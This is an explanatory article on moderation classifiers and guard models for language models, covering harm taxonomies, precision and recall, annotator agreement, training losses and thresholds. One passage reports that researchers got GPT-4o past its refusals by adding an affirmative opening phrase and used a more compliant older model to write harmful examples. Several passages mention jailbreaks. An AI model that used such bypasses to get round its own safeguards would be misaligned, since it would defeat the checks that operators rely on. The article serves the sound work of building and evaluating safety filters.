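# Moderation classifiers for language models: training cost, fixed taxonomies and unsafe content they miss

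## What a moderation classifier is and where it is used

A moderation classifier is a model that scores or labels text according to whether it is unsafe, often with the category of harm. Publishers and online platforms adopted these classifiers to manage comment sections. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now use them to check users' prompts, the model's answers, and the text used to train the model.

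*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's moderation classifier, which gives a text eight scores between 0 and 1. Five are for broad categories (sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment) and three are for severe forms (sexual content involving minors, hate that threatens violence, and graphic violence). The operator chooses a threshold for each category, and the system flags a text when a score is above its threshold. The paper uses the sentence "I will kill you" as an example of violent content. With invented numbers, that sentence might score 0.92 for violence, 0.55 for harassment and near zero for the other six categories. If the threshold is 0.8 for violence and 0.7 for harassment, the system flags the sentence for violence only. An operator who needs a single verdict can use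 the highest score, here 0.92.

The operator then decides what to do with the text, such as blocking it, having it rewritten, or sending it to a human reviewer. If the sentence came from training data, the developer can remove it. None of these actions determines whether the sentence was a threat. Markov and colleagues point out that the same words may be unobjectionable in fiction, and the four words alone don't show whether they are a threat or part of a story.

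A score of 0.92 does not mean there is a 92% chance that the text is unsafe. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that Google's Perspective API, for years the most widely used tool of this kind, normalises its scores against a set of texts of which half are toxic. The proportion in real traffic is very different. Researchers nonetheless turned the scores into yes-or-no labels at thresholds such as 0.7, often without reporting the threshold.

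### Prompts, outputs and training data

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports that most commercial models that customers reach over the internet come with input and output filters, or with a step that rewrites the user's prompt. Checking the prompt and checking the output are different tasks, even within one conversation. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a user asks a harmless question about how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot recommends the crime of stealing one from a zoo. A tool that scores isolated text, without any indication of who wrote it, cannot apply one standard to people who ask for information and another to systems that supply it.

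Filtering training data is the least visible of the three uses. Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering and product at Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, said in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used Perspective to evaluate their models' output and to reduce harmful training data. Of 223 research papers that used Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues counted 29 that filtered training text with it and 61 that evaluated language models with it.

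A classifier that checks prompts or answers delays the conversation, so it has to finish in a fraction of a second. Perspective offered a response time of 100 milliseconds. *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) reports a median below 30 milliseconds for its own family of classifiers on texts of 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A classifier that filters a training corpus can run for days because no user is waiting for it, but it has to get through everything the developer has collected, often trillions of tokens, before training can start. A model that is affordable for a modest stream of chat messages can therefore be too expensive for a corpus.

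Some mistakes are also harder to undo than others. If the system blocks a harmless prompt, the user can rephrase it and the operator can quickly adjust the threshold. If a user has already read an unsafe answer, the operator can only stop the next one. Errors in filtering training data last longest. Hartmann and colleagues stress that this filtering happens before the model exists, so the model can't learn from text the classifier wrongly removes. They note that Perspective flags African-American English and reclaimed slurs too often, and that a developer who also uses Perspective to evaluate the finished model will not see the loss. Missing unsafe text is no easier to repair, because the text has already shaped the model by the time anyone notices.

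### Precision, recall and the area under the curve

Researchers compare classifiers by running them on texts that people have already labelled and counting the errors. If a test set holds 1,000 texts and 50 are unsafe, the base rate, or share of unsafe texts, is 5%. The table gives invented results for such a test set, using one classifier at four thresholds.

| Threshold | Texts flagged | Unsafe texts among them | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
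|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 22 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 60 | 40 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 2.1% |
| 0.2 | 150 | 48 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 10.7% |
| 0 | 1,000 | 50 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 100% |

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are unsafe. At a threshold of 0.5, it is 40 out of 60, or 0.67. Recall is the share of unsafe texts that the classifier flags, 40 out of 50, or 0.80. The false-positive rate is the share of safe texts that it flags, 20 out of 950, or 2.1%. Some papers combine precision and recall into their harmonic mean, F1, which is 0.73 at this threshold. Raising the threshold generally increases precision and reduces recall.

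Accuracy, the share of all texts judged correctly, is a poor measure when most texts are safe. At the threshold of 0.5, the classifier gets 970 of 1,000 texts right, but a program that flags nothing gets 950. Markov and colleagues had the same problem when they audited the people who labelled their data. Annotators and auditors agreed on nearly everything because nearly everything was safe, so the researchers switched to auditing samples that an annotator had labelled unsafe or that the model had scored above 50%, and computed F1 on those.

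In live traffic the base rate is usually far below 5%. Among the user prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful content with threats. At that rate, a million prompts would include 400 that involve self-harm. If the classifier from the table, at a threshold of 0.5, kept its recall of 80% and its false-positive rate of 2.1%, it would catch 320 of the 400 and also flag about 21,000 harmless prompts. Its precision would fall from 67% to 1.5%, even though the classifier had not changed. A false-positive rate that seems negligible on a test set can therefore produce more false alarms than a team of reviewers can handle.

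Since each threshold gives a different precision and recall, researchers often report the area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC. They commonly compute it by multiplying the precision at each threshold by the recall gained there and adding the results. For the four thresholds in the table, this gives 0.40 × 0.91 + 0.40 × 0.67 + 0.16 × 0.32 + 0.04 × 0.05, or about 0.68 (a real calculation uses every distinct score). A classifier that ranks all unsafe texts above all safe ones gets 1, while one that ranks at random gets roughly the base rate, 0.05 here. AUPRCs from test sets with different base rates are therefore not directly comparable.

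AUPRC also needs graded scores. Inan and colleagues could not compute it for Microsoft's content safety service, which returned a whole-number severity from 0 to 6, or for GPT-4 used as a moderator. They reported precision, recall and F1 for those two instead.

### From word lists to guard models

The simplest automatic filter is a word list, which flags any text that contains a listed term. It takes little compute and anyone can inspect it, but it can't distinguish an insult from a quotation of that insult, and it misses deliberate misspellings. Classifiers instead learn from examples. People label many texts, and a model learns which patterns go with which label.

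Jigsaw launched Perspective API on this principle in 2017. It scores short texts for toxicity, which Jigsaw defines as rude or unreasonable comments likely to drive people out of a discussion, and for related attributes such as insult, threat and identity attack. The service was free, and Jigsaw (2021) reported 500 million requests a day by February 2021. It still had some of the weakness of word lists. In Jigsaw's early tests, it scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic because the sentence named an identity. Jigsaw published that failure, but it did not give the model version numbers when it retrained it. Hartmann and colleagues describe a rescoring of RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of test prompts, in which a later version of Perspective labelled 49% fewer prompts toxic.

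Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after 31 December 2026. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind and offers no direct help with migration.

OpenAI's classifier, which Markov and colleagues described in 2022, widened the range of harms beyond toxicity. They started from a GPT model, replaced its final layer with eight small output networks, one per category, and trained it partly on samples of OpenAI's traffic. They intended it for checking the inputs and outputs of language models and for filtering datasets. OpenAI had extended the list to eleven categories by late 2023 and thirteen by 2026.

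Inan and colleagues designed Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, to address four problems they saw in existing moderation tools. The tools did not distinguish users from chatbots, enforced a fixed policy, ran on small models, and were available only through a paid or rate-limited service, so developers could not retrain them. (Perspective was free, so the complaint about payment does not apply to every tool.) Llama Guard is a guard model, which is a moderation classifier made by fine-tuning a language model, in this case the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. It receives a list of harm categories, a conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's or the chatbot's part. It generates the word "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, a code for each category violated. The probability of that first word serves as the score.

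Llama Guard reached an AUPRC of 0.945 on prompts from its own test set, compared with 0.764 for OpenAI's classifier and 0.728 for Perspective. OpenAI's classifier scored slightly higher on OpenAI's test set, with 0.856 to Llama Guard's 0.847. Llama Guard and OpenAI's classifier each did best on data labelled under their own rules, which is a reason to be careful with any developer's claim to have the strongest classifier.

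Guard models of this type dominate in 2026. Stepanov and Smechov list Llama Guard's successors alongside WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI), ShieldGemma (Google) and Granite Guardian (IBM), and give the typical size as 7 to 22 billion parameters. Every check requires at least one extra run of a large language model. Smaller encoder models avoid much of this computation. An encoder processes the whole text and the candidate labels together and outputs scores directly, without generating a verdict token by token. GLiGuard has about 300 million parameters, and the smallest versions of Opir have fewer than 100 million.

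A linear probe is smaller still. This very simple classifier takes as input a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a text, so the language model has already done most of the computation. Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, used a probe to find training examples that had taught an open model, OLMo 2 7B, to comply with harmful requests it had previously refused. Goodfire reports that removing the flagged examples and retraining reduced the behaviour by 63% and that, once the probe was trained, this method cost a tenth as much as the alternatives it tried.

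Other models take a written policy, which sets out what is allowed, as part of their input. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B can reason through a customer's own policy step by step before giving a verdict, or skip the reasoning to answer faster. These models are not sharply distinct from ordinary guard models, since Llama Guard also receives its categories as text.

### The case against classifiers

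Moderation classifiers draw the sharpest doubts when they are used to clean training data. In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) object that these classifiers take significant computation to train, are limited by predefined taxonomies (lists of harm categories) that make them slow to adapt to new concerns, and "lack insight into the training process". They propose using data attribution instead, a family of methods that estimate how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour of the model.

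The cost of a moderation classifier depends on whether a developer builds or downloads it. Building a guard model means paying for labels and computing time. A developer who downloads Llama Guard avoids those training costs but still has to run a 7-billion-parameter model over every document in the corpus. The criticism that taxonomies are fixed applies fully to Perspective, which has a handful of attributes that users cannot change. It applies less to guard models, because an operator can rewrite the categories in the prompt, although the model may not apply unfamiliar ones correctly.

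The remark about the training process is more fundamental, since it would apply even to a free classifier with perfect categories. A classifier scores what a text says, which can be a bad guide to what a model learns from it. If someone in a training example asks for instructions to build a bomb and the assistant declines, a classifier may well flag the text because it is full of dangerous words, yet training on it makes a model more likely to refuse. The abstract of Pan and colleagues' revised paper, *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*, repeats the objections about cost and taxonomies but drops this one, although the proposed method still compares training examples with known unsafe ones through representations such as a model's hidden states.

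## Why a classifier needs a taxonomy and labels

A moderation classifier learns from examples that people or other models have already labeled. In supervised training, the model scores a text, and the training program measures the gap between the score and the label, then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the gap a little smaller. After many thousands of these steps, the model can also score new texts that resemble its training examples. This process doesn't test whether the labels are right, so the developer has to decide what counts as unsafe before training starts.

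Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, write out this gap, called the loss, for their small encoder model. For one text and one harm category, let y be the label (1 if the text belongs to the category, 0 if it does not) and p the model's score. The loss is

L = −[y × ln p + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

Suppose the model gives "I will kill you" a score of 0.9 for violence. If the label is 1, the loss is 0.11 and training changes little. If an annotator took the sentence for dialogue from a novel and entered 0, the loss is 2.30, and training pushes the score down nine times as hard as a label of 1 would push it up. GLiGuard's training adds up one such loss term for each of 14 harm categories. A harm without a category has no term, so training doesn't fit the category scores to it.

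### From a rule to a training example

Most taxonomies start from a written policy. To build a test set for guard models, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, collected more than 150 policy documents from eight domains, including social media, finance and law. They used GPT-4o to extract over 400 risk categories and 1,000 narrower rules. Language models with weak safety training then wrote texts that break a given rule, and a second step turned these into safe texts on the same topic. The narrower rules clarify what each category covers. For example, the name of the social media category "child sexual exploitation" doesn't make clear whether fiction counts, but a rule under it bans sharing abuse material even if it is fictional or AI-generated.

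Using human annotators takes more steps. If a platform's policy says "Do not attack people because of their nationality," a developer who wants to train a classifier on that rule first needs a category definition. In OpenAI's 2022 taxonomy, Markov and colleagues define hateful content as threatening, insulting or derogatory content that targets a group, or its members, because of their identity. Annotators need more detail, so the taxonomy divides the category. Calls for violence, derogatory stereotypes and support for hateful statements count as hateful, but neutral mentions of a group and hate speech quoted in order to comment on it do not.

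An annotator then applies the definitions to a text. In the training examples that Markov and colleagues print, "D3ath to all immigrants" has the label 1 and "Threatening to kill all immigrants will get you thrown in jail" has the label 0. The model receives only the text and the label, so it has to infer the reason for the label from other examples.

Some texts don't clearly fit one definition, so two annotators can both follow the instructions and still label the same text differently. An invented example is the post "My uncle always said immigrants are dishonest. After last week I keep thinking about that." One annotator could read it as a quotation with a comment, which is allowed, while another could read it as support for the uncle's view, which is prohibited.

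Markov and colleagues held regular calibration sessions to discuss such cases, then added examples and clearer definitions to the instructions. To find wrong labels in data they had already collected, they split the training set in two, trained a model on each half, and used each model to score the other half. They flagged examples whose score contradicted the label and checked a random portion of them. If more than 30% of that portion had wrong labels, annotators relabelled all the flagged examples.

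### Four taxonomies compared

Developers have written many taxonomies, which differ in length and purpose. OpenAI's 2022 list, since extended, is the shortest of the four below. Meta took the categories for Llama Guard 3 from a list of hazards maintained by MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes benchmarks. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) generated training prompts for their guard model from 13 subcategories of harm, plus "other harms". *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes the taxonomy that Roblox, a gaming platform with many young users, has for its own guard model.

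| Taxonomy | Categories | Some of what it covers | No heading of its own for |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2022) | 8 | Sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm, harassment | Fraud, privacy, misinformation |
| MLCommons AILuminate v1.0 | 12 | Hate, self-harm, child sexual exploitation, specialised advice | Profanity, elections |
| WildGuard | 13, plus "other harms" | Private information, copyright, stereotypes, cyberattacks, fraud | Child sexual exploitation, weapons |
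| Roblox | 25 | Profanity, political figures, paid random items, directing users off the platform | Medical, legal or financial advice |

Even the number of categories can be uncertain. Nandwana and colleagues list 25 for Roblox but say their published test set covers 23. The test set's breakdown shows examples for 22 categories and a group with no violation. Intellectual property has one example and paid random items have two, so a score on the test set is almost no evidence of how well a classifier detects either.

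The table's last column matters in practice because a message can fit a category in one taxonomy and none in another. "This chat is slow, message me on Discord instead" falls under Roblox's category for directing users off the platform, since a company that moderates children's conversations has reason to keep them where it can see them. The message fits no category in the other three taxonomies. A request for an email in which a fake bank asks customers for their passwords is fraud under WildGuard's list, but it matches none of OpenAI's eight categories. Nandwana and colleagues point out that a category's meaning can also depend on the audience, since conversation about dating may be fine in a product for adults and unacceptable in one for minors.

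Rao and colleagues tested classifiers on prompts labeled under another developer's definitions. OpenAI's moderation service reached an F1 of 0.79 on OpenAI's own test set and 0.12 on WildGuard's. WildGuard's model scored 0.89 on its own test set and 0.72 on OpenAI's. Many of the WildGuard prompts are jailbreaks, which hide a harmful request inside a harmless-looking one, but OpenAI's service scored only 0.16 even on the direct requests. Differences in category probably cause much of that gap, although the prompts also differ in style because language models wrote most of WildGuard's.

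Researchers compare classifiers by mapping one taxonomy onto another, which loses information. *Sensitive Content Classification in Social Media* (2024) used only five of Llama Guard 2's 11 categories. It merged three of those (sexual content, sex-related crimes and child sexual exploitation) into one category for sexually explicit material, which groups legal erotica with serious crimes. *LionGuard 2* (2025), which describes a classifier developed for local and multilingual use, maps both animal abuse and child abuse to the more severe level of "misconduct". Its taxonomy has no counterpart to another tool's category for promoting extremism.

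A shared standard would reduce this problem. To start its list, an MLCommons working group interviewed 12 civil society experts and reviewed more than 25 existing taxonomies over ten weeks, according to *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024). Developers still modify that list. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) merges the 12 MLCommons hazards into seven categories so that each has enough training examples, and leaves out elections because that part of the standard is unstable. *BELLS-O* (2026), an evaluation of moderation tools, rejects existing lists as either too detailed (one has over 50 categories) or incomplete, and introduces its own 11-category taxonomy.

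### How far annotators agree

Once a taxonomy exists, people use it to label examples, and dataset papers usually report how often they agreed. The simplest measure is the share of judgements that match. *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) reports about 74% for an NVIDIA dataset labelled by a team of 12 trained annotators, with at least three judgements per example. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports 96.11% for four researchers who labelled 720 real prompts to a chatbot as toxic or not.

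The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because only 7.22% of those prompts were toxic. Two people who each marked 7.22% of the prompts at random would agree 86.6% of the time, nearly always on "not toxic". Measures such as Fleiss' kappa correct for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by the largest possible improvement on chance. A value of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If the 96.11% is an average over pairs of annotators, it corresponds to a kappa of roughly (0.961 − 0.866) / (1 − 0.866), or 0.71.

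Correcting for chance agreement can reverse a ranking. In *Just Say No* (2021), five crowd workers judged each of 2,000 conversation threads. They agreed on whether a comment was offensive 82.8% of the time and on its stance towards earlier comments 85.1% of the time. But Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted like kappa, was 0.42 for offensiveness and only 0.22 for stance.

Rao and colleagues report annotator agreement, measured by kappa, on three questions about the same 1,725 prompt-response pairs. Kappa was 0.72 for whether the chatbot had refused, 0.55 for whether the prompt was harmful and 0.50 for whether the response was harmful. Annotators can judge refusal mostly from what happened in the conversation, but judging harm also requires a view of what a chatbot ought to do. The annotators had passed a screening test and worked from written definitions, so carelessness is unlikely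 to explain the whole difference.

Disagreement among annotators limits what a classifier can learn. Suppose that 40% of annotators would call posts like the one about the uncle hateful, and that each post gets the label of one randomly chosen annotator. The score with the lowest average loss is then 0.4, so a well-trained model will give all such posts a score near 0.4, however much data it is trained on. Using the majority vote of three annotators only lowers the share of these posts labeled hateful to about 35% (3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³), and the label on a particular post still depends on who judged it.

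The same arithmetic applies to the test set. A classifier that calls every such post safe, as most annotators did, would still be marked wrong on 35% of them. When many test examples are like this, a difference of a point or two between classifiers may reflect which annotators labeled the examples. Rao and colleagues used GPT-4 to check labels in their training data and found that it matched the majority human label on 92% of prompts but only 82% of responses. Nearly one in five response labels would therefore differ if people had assigned them, though Rao and colleagues regard the agreement as confirmation of high quality.

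Researchers sometimes remove the difficult examples. In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a dataset for finance, medicine and law. They had three language models assign each example to a category and kept it only if at least two chose the same one. They therefore dropped an example if all three models considered it unsafe but each gave a different reason. The rule removed 4.8% of the specialised examples. This makes the remaining labels more consistent, but the classifier is then not trained on ambiguous texts, which operators will still receive from users.

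Another approach is to give ambiguous cases their own label. Ghosh and colleagues let annotators choose "Needs Caution", and Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models, has a third label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. An operator still has to decide how to treat these cases. NVIDIA's earlier Aegis models came in a defensive version, which treats "Needs Caution" as unsafe, and a permissive one, which treats it as safe. In tests by Rao and colleagues, the defensive version did better on WildGuard's prompts (an F1 of 0.79 against 0.72) and the permissive version did better on OpenAI's (0.75 against 0.68). Neither version is more accurate in general, because the two test sets use different thresholds for what counts as unsafe.

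Majority-vote labels also depend on who the annotators are. Markov and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Zeerak Waseem, which found that feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagreed with crowd workers when labelling hate speech. If the people a slur targets are a minority among the annotators, majority voting can remove their view from the data, and a high agreement figure would not show the loss.

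### What fixed categories are good for

The reasons to keep a fixed list of categories despite these difficulties are largely practical. Written definitions help an operator apply the same rule to the same text over time, and show an auditor or customer which rule was applied. Ghosh and colleagues note that a deployed system usually has to tell users why it blocked a request, and the label "unsafe" alone doesn't give a reason.

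Categories also let a system respond differently to different kinds of content. A message about suicide may call for a helpline number, sexual material involving a child may require a report to the authorities, and profanity may only need to be masked with asterisks. Zaratiana and colleagues say their model predicts categories as well as a verdict to support this kind of routing and audit logs.

Categories also make errors easier to find. A classifier with 90% recall overall could be missing most self-harm content if self-harm is rare in the test set. Markov and colleagues calculate annotators' error rates separately for each category, so they can see which definition leads to errors and retrain annotators on it. They also report that subcategories can greatly reduce disagreement, because an annotator with a subcategory for quoted hate speech no longer has to guess where it belongs.

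Comparisons between developers require a taxonomy that is public as well as fixed. *AILuminate* (2025), which presents the MLCommons standard, describes a common set of hazards as the first step towards a shared language for companies, researchers and regulators. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* argues that verdicts under a private taxonomy cannot be compared or cited.

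It is less clear that categories make a classifier more accurate. Ghosh and colleagues trained versions of a guard model with and without nine fine-grained categories, such as malware and fraud, that supplement their 12 core ones. The version without the nine had a lower average F1 on outside test sets (0.787 versus 0.803) but a higher F1 on OpenAI's prompts (0.789 versus 0.759). The extra categories helped most on test sets that contain those harms.

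Someone has to keep revising a fixed taxonomy. The MLCommons group expected to update its taxonomy frequently. Ghosh and colleagues built revision into the labelling by letting annotators choose "Other" and describe the harm in their own words, and they derived the nine fine-grained categories from those descriptions. This method can only find harms that already appear in the collected texts.

### The taxonomy inside a single "unsafe" label

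A classifier that returns only "safe" or "unsafe" can still depend on a taxonomy through its data. WildGuard's model answers yes or no when asked whether a prompt is harmful, and names no category, but its developers generated most of its harmful training prompts from the 13 subcategories. The instructions for the people who labelled the test set also name groups of harm, such as malicious uses and misinformation, and ask annotators to use common sense for anything else.

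The number of training examples in each category matters as much as the list of categories. WildGuard's synthetic training prompts include 6,343 on stereotypes and discrimination and 1,599 on cyberattacks. The model therefore trains on about four times as many examples of the first category, although no policy gives it four times the priority. Ghosh and colleagues analysed the topics in the WildGuard data and found that child sexual abuse and suicide were poorly represented. A developer could not have discovered this from the yes-or-no labels alone.

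Binary datasets can also inherit categories from older classifiers. Rao and colleagues took 1,888 prompts from real conversations and used OpenAI's moderation service to decide which were harmful, so for those prompts "harmful" means whatever OpenAI's categories cover. To save labour in their first round of collection, Lin and colleagues treated any prompt with a Perspective score below about 0.04 as non-toxic, so they did not have to read 4,668 of the 7,599 prompts. Their trial suggested that this would miss only one toxic prompt in 48, but it meant that a prompt in that round could be labelled toxic only if its Perspective score reached the threshold.

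When a language model is used as a judge, the definition of harm moves into the model. Rao and colleagues had GPT-4 label prompts by asking whether a request should be answered "according to reasonable AI assistant policies". The question doesn't list any harms, so GPT-4 has to rely on a list drawn from its training, which outsiders cannot inspect.

A classifier can learn a rule from its training examples that nobody intended. Markov and colleagues found that a version of their classifier could label the phrase "all immigrants" as hateful on its own. They identified a likely cause in the training data, where 17 of the 21 examples containing the phrase were labeled as hate. Even if all 21 labels were correct, the model would still have learned to treat the phrase itself as a sign of hate.

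## How the classifier is trained and what that costs

After defining a taxonomy, a developer needs texts to label. For Llama Guard, Inan and colleagues started with Anthropic's dataset of human preferences for harmless answers. They kept the first prompt of each conversation and used one of Meta's Llama models to write new answers, some of which complied and some of which refused. Meta's in-house red team, which normally tries to provoke models into misbehaving, then labeled each prompt and each answer separately as safe or unsafe and assigned each a category. This produced 13,997 pairs, with three-quarters used for training and the rest for testing.

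The collection is uneven, with 3,915 prompts about planning crimes and only 89 about suicide and self-harm. A random split leaves roughly 67 self-harm prompts for training and 22 for testing, so Llama Guard's AUPRC of 0.842 in that category is based on very few examples.

Developers often generate synthetic examples to fill such gaps. Choi and colleagues wanted harmful requests phrased in the jargon of finance, medicine and law, which existing guard models tended to miss. They collected 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o write harmful prompts about them, such as a request for ways to "obscure high haircuts in asset evaluations". In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so this is a request for help with misleading investors.

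GPT-4o's safety training made it refuse the researchers' instructions until they added an affirmative opening phrase. They used an older Mistral model to write the harmful answers, because it complies more readily than recent models, and a newer model, Gemma 3, to write refusals. The finished training set has 56,653 examples, but only 19,907 cover the three specialised fields. The other 36,746 come from real chatbot conversations and existing datasets.

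### Labels and harmless near-misses

A stronger model can replace human annotators for some or all of the labels. Zaratiana and colleagues trained GLiGuard on WildGuard's training set and reused its labels for whether each text was safe and whether each answer was a refusal. They describe these labels as human, although WildGuard's developers relied partly on GPT-4 for them. GPT-4.1 then assigned a harm category to each unsafe example and a jailbreak strategy to each unsafe prompt. Safe examples were automatically labelled "benign", which saved the cost of querying GPT-4.1.

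GLiGuard can assign several harm categories to one text, but GPT-4.1 assigned only one to each training example. If a training text contains both a threat and a home address, one of the two categories gets a 0, and training lowers the score for that category even though it applies.

The developer also needs near-misses, harmless texts that resemble harmful ones. Without them, a classifier can do well in training by reacting to words such as "gun" or "poison". Choi and colleagues turned Wikipedia articles about their technical terms into harmless questions, so that a word like "haircut" appears in both safe and unsafe examples. Stepanov and Smechov's taxonomy for their Opir classifiers includes near-misses among its 24 detailed labels for safe content, such as defensive cybersecurity and replies to hate speech.

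GLiGuard makes the kind of mistake that near-misses are meant to prevent. It flagged the question "Like a gun?" as violence and a question about the worst part of family gatherings as hate. Zaratiana and colleagues attribute such errors to surface wording. They also consider many of the test labels wrong, including one benchmark's "safe" label for a request for a hit man, so not every "false positive" in their results is a classifier error.

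### Fine-tuning and reading the score

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing language model on the new examples. A guard model learns to write its verdict as text, so its loss is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. Let x be the whole input, which consists of the instruction, the harm categories and the conversation. If the correct output is "unsafe" followed by the code O3 for criminal planning, and if one ignores the line break between them, the loss is

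L = −[ln P(unsafe | x) + ln P(O3 | x, unsafe)]

If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.6 and then gives O3 a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.51 + 0.69 = 1.20. For a safe example, the loss is −ln P(safe | x), since there is no category to predict.

The same probabilities provide the score. Before it writes a token, a language model computes a number z, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It turns these into probabilities with the softmax function:

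P(unsafe | x) = exp(z for "unsafe") / sum of exp(z) over all tokens

Suppose the logit is 2.0 for "unsafe" and 0.5 for "safe", and every other token has negligible probability. The score is then 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65), or 0.82. An operator with a threshold of 0.7 would flag the text, and one with a threshold of 0.9 would not, although the model would write "unsafe" in both cases. To get a score for a single category, Inan and colleagues list only that category in the input and run the model again, so scoring every category in a twelve-category taxonomy takes twelve runs.

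A guard model also has to learn to use the list of categories it receives, so Inan and colleagues altered the list during training. Sometimes they removed categories that the text did not violate and kept the label, and sometimes they removed every category it did violate and changed the label to "safe". A request for bomb-making instructions thus becomes a "safe" example when the list has no category covering weapons or crime. They also shuffled the category numbers so that the model could not memorise O3 as criminal planning.

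GLiGuard is an encoder, so it scores labels instead of generating a verdict as text. Its input lists the name of each task and its possible labels, followed by the text to classify, and a small network converts the encoder's representation of each label into a logit. Softmax turns the logits for "safe" and "unsafe" into probabilities that add up to 1, while each harm category gets its own probability because several can apply at once. The training loss is the sum of the losses for all tasks. During training, each label was dropped 15% of the time and each whole task 5% of the time, so that the model would work with shorter lists of labels and tasks.

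### Choosing the thresholds

The developer or operator then decides which scores count as unsafe. The procedure in Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, starts with the false alarms that the operator can tolerate. They trained one classifier to check prompts to Claude and another to check its answers, and tried many combinations of thresholds. They accepted a combination only if it met three limits:

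- at most a 0.5-percentage-point rise in false positives on longer conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot logs
- at most 5% false positives on single prompts from WildChat
- at most a 5-point rise on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful

The researchers chose the remaining combination that caught the most jailbreaks. They had prioritized robustness in an earlier prototype, which refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website.

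Zaratiana and colleagues instead kept GLiGuard's threshold for harm categories at 0.5 on every test set. They added a term to the loss to reduce overconfident scores, and they compared rules for combining the outputs. Calling a text unsafe whenever GLiGuard predicts any harm category, even if its main verdict is "safe", raised the average F1 on prompts from 0.870 to 0.877 but lowered F1 on OpenAI's test set from 0.730 to 0.690. An operator whose traffic resembles that test set would do better without the rule, so operators have reason to test these settings on their own data.

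### A large guard model or a small encoder

GLiGuard is roughly 1/25 the size of a typical guard model. Its developers compared it with larger models on five sets of prompts and four sets of answers. The last column of the table gives their average for answers, recalculated without the SafeRLHF set.

| Model | Parameters | F1 on prompts | F1 on answers | F1 on answers without SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
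| WildGuard | 7 billion | 0.880 | 0.824 | 0.885 |
| NemoGuard (NVIDIA) | 8 billion | 0.846 | 0.759 | 0.820 |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 0.887 | 0.841 | 0.886 |
| GLiGuard | 0.3 billion | 0.877 | 0.827 | 0.821 |

On prompts, the small model, GLiGuard, is within about a point of the best model in the table. The comparison with WildGuard is especially useful because both models learned from the same texts. On answers, GLiGuard ranks second because of SafeRLHF, where it leads the next-best model by 14 points. Without that test set, it falls more than six points behind WildGuard and Qwen3Guard. It does worst on XSTest, which contains harmless material that looks harmful, scoring 0.743 against WildGuard's 0.947. An operator who cares most about false alarms on answers therefore has a reason to pay for the larger WildGuard.

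The small model, GLiGuard, is much faster. On one NVIDIA A100 GPU, it processed a text of 1,024 tokens in 73 milliseconds, while the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard took 486. Size explains only part of the gap. ShieldGemma has 27 billion parameters but took 314 milliseconds, because it writes a single yes or no while Qwen3Guard writes several lines. An operator who needs only a score can stop a guard model after the first token and save much of that time.

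Adding a category to a guard model can be as simple as describing it in the input. With its own categories, Llama Guard reached an AUPRC of 0.837 on OpenAI's test set. Substituting OpenAI's categories raised this to 0.847, and adding two to four examples per category raised it to 0.872. These scores measure only how well the model separated safe from unsafe content, and it did worse when it had to name the right category.

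If the description is not enough, the developer can fine-tune the model again. Inan and colleagues did this with training data from ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot prompts labelled by Lin and colleagues. Llama Guard fine-tuned on 20% of the data matched plain Llama 2 fine-tuned on all of it. Evidently, some of what Llama Guard had learned about moderation in its earlier training carried over to a different set of rules.

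GLiGuard also receives its categories as text, so an operator can type in a new one, but the model may not recognise it. Zaratiana and colleagues claim flexibility only for combinations of the tasks and labels used in training, and they leave tests with other taxonomies to future work. An operator who needs a reliable new category will probably have to collect examples and train the model again.

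### Training data from written rules

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic developed Constitutional Classifiers, which don't need an annotator to judge each example. The developers start with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifier should block and allow. For chemical weapons, the prohibited classes include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted ones include explaining high-school chemistry. Anthropic's shorter account of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), illustrates the distinction with recipes for mustard and mustard gas.

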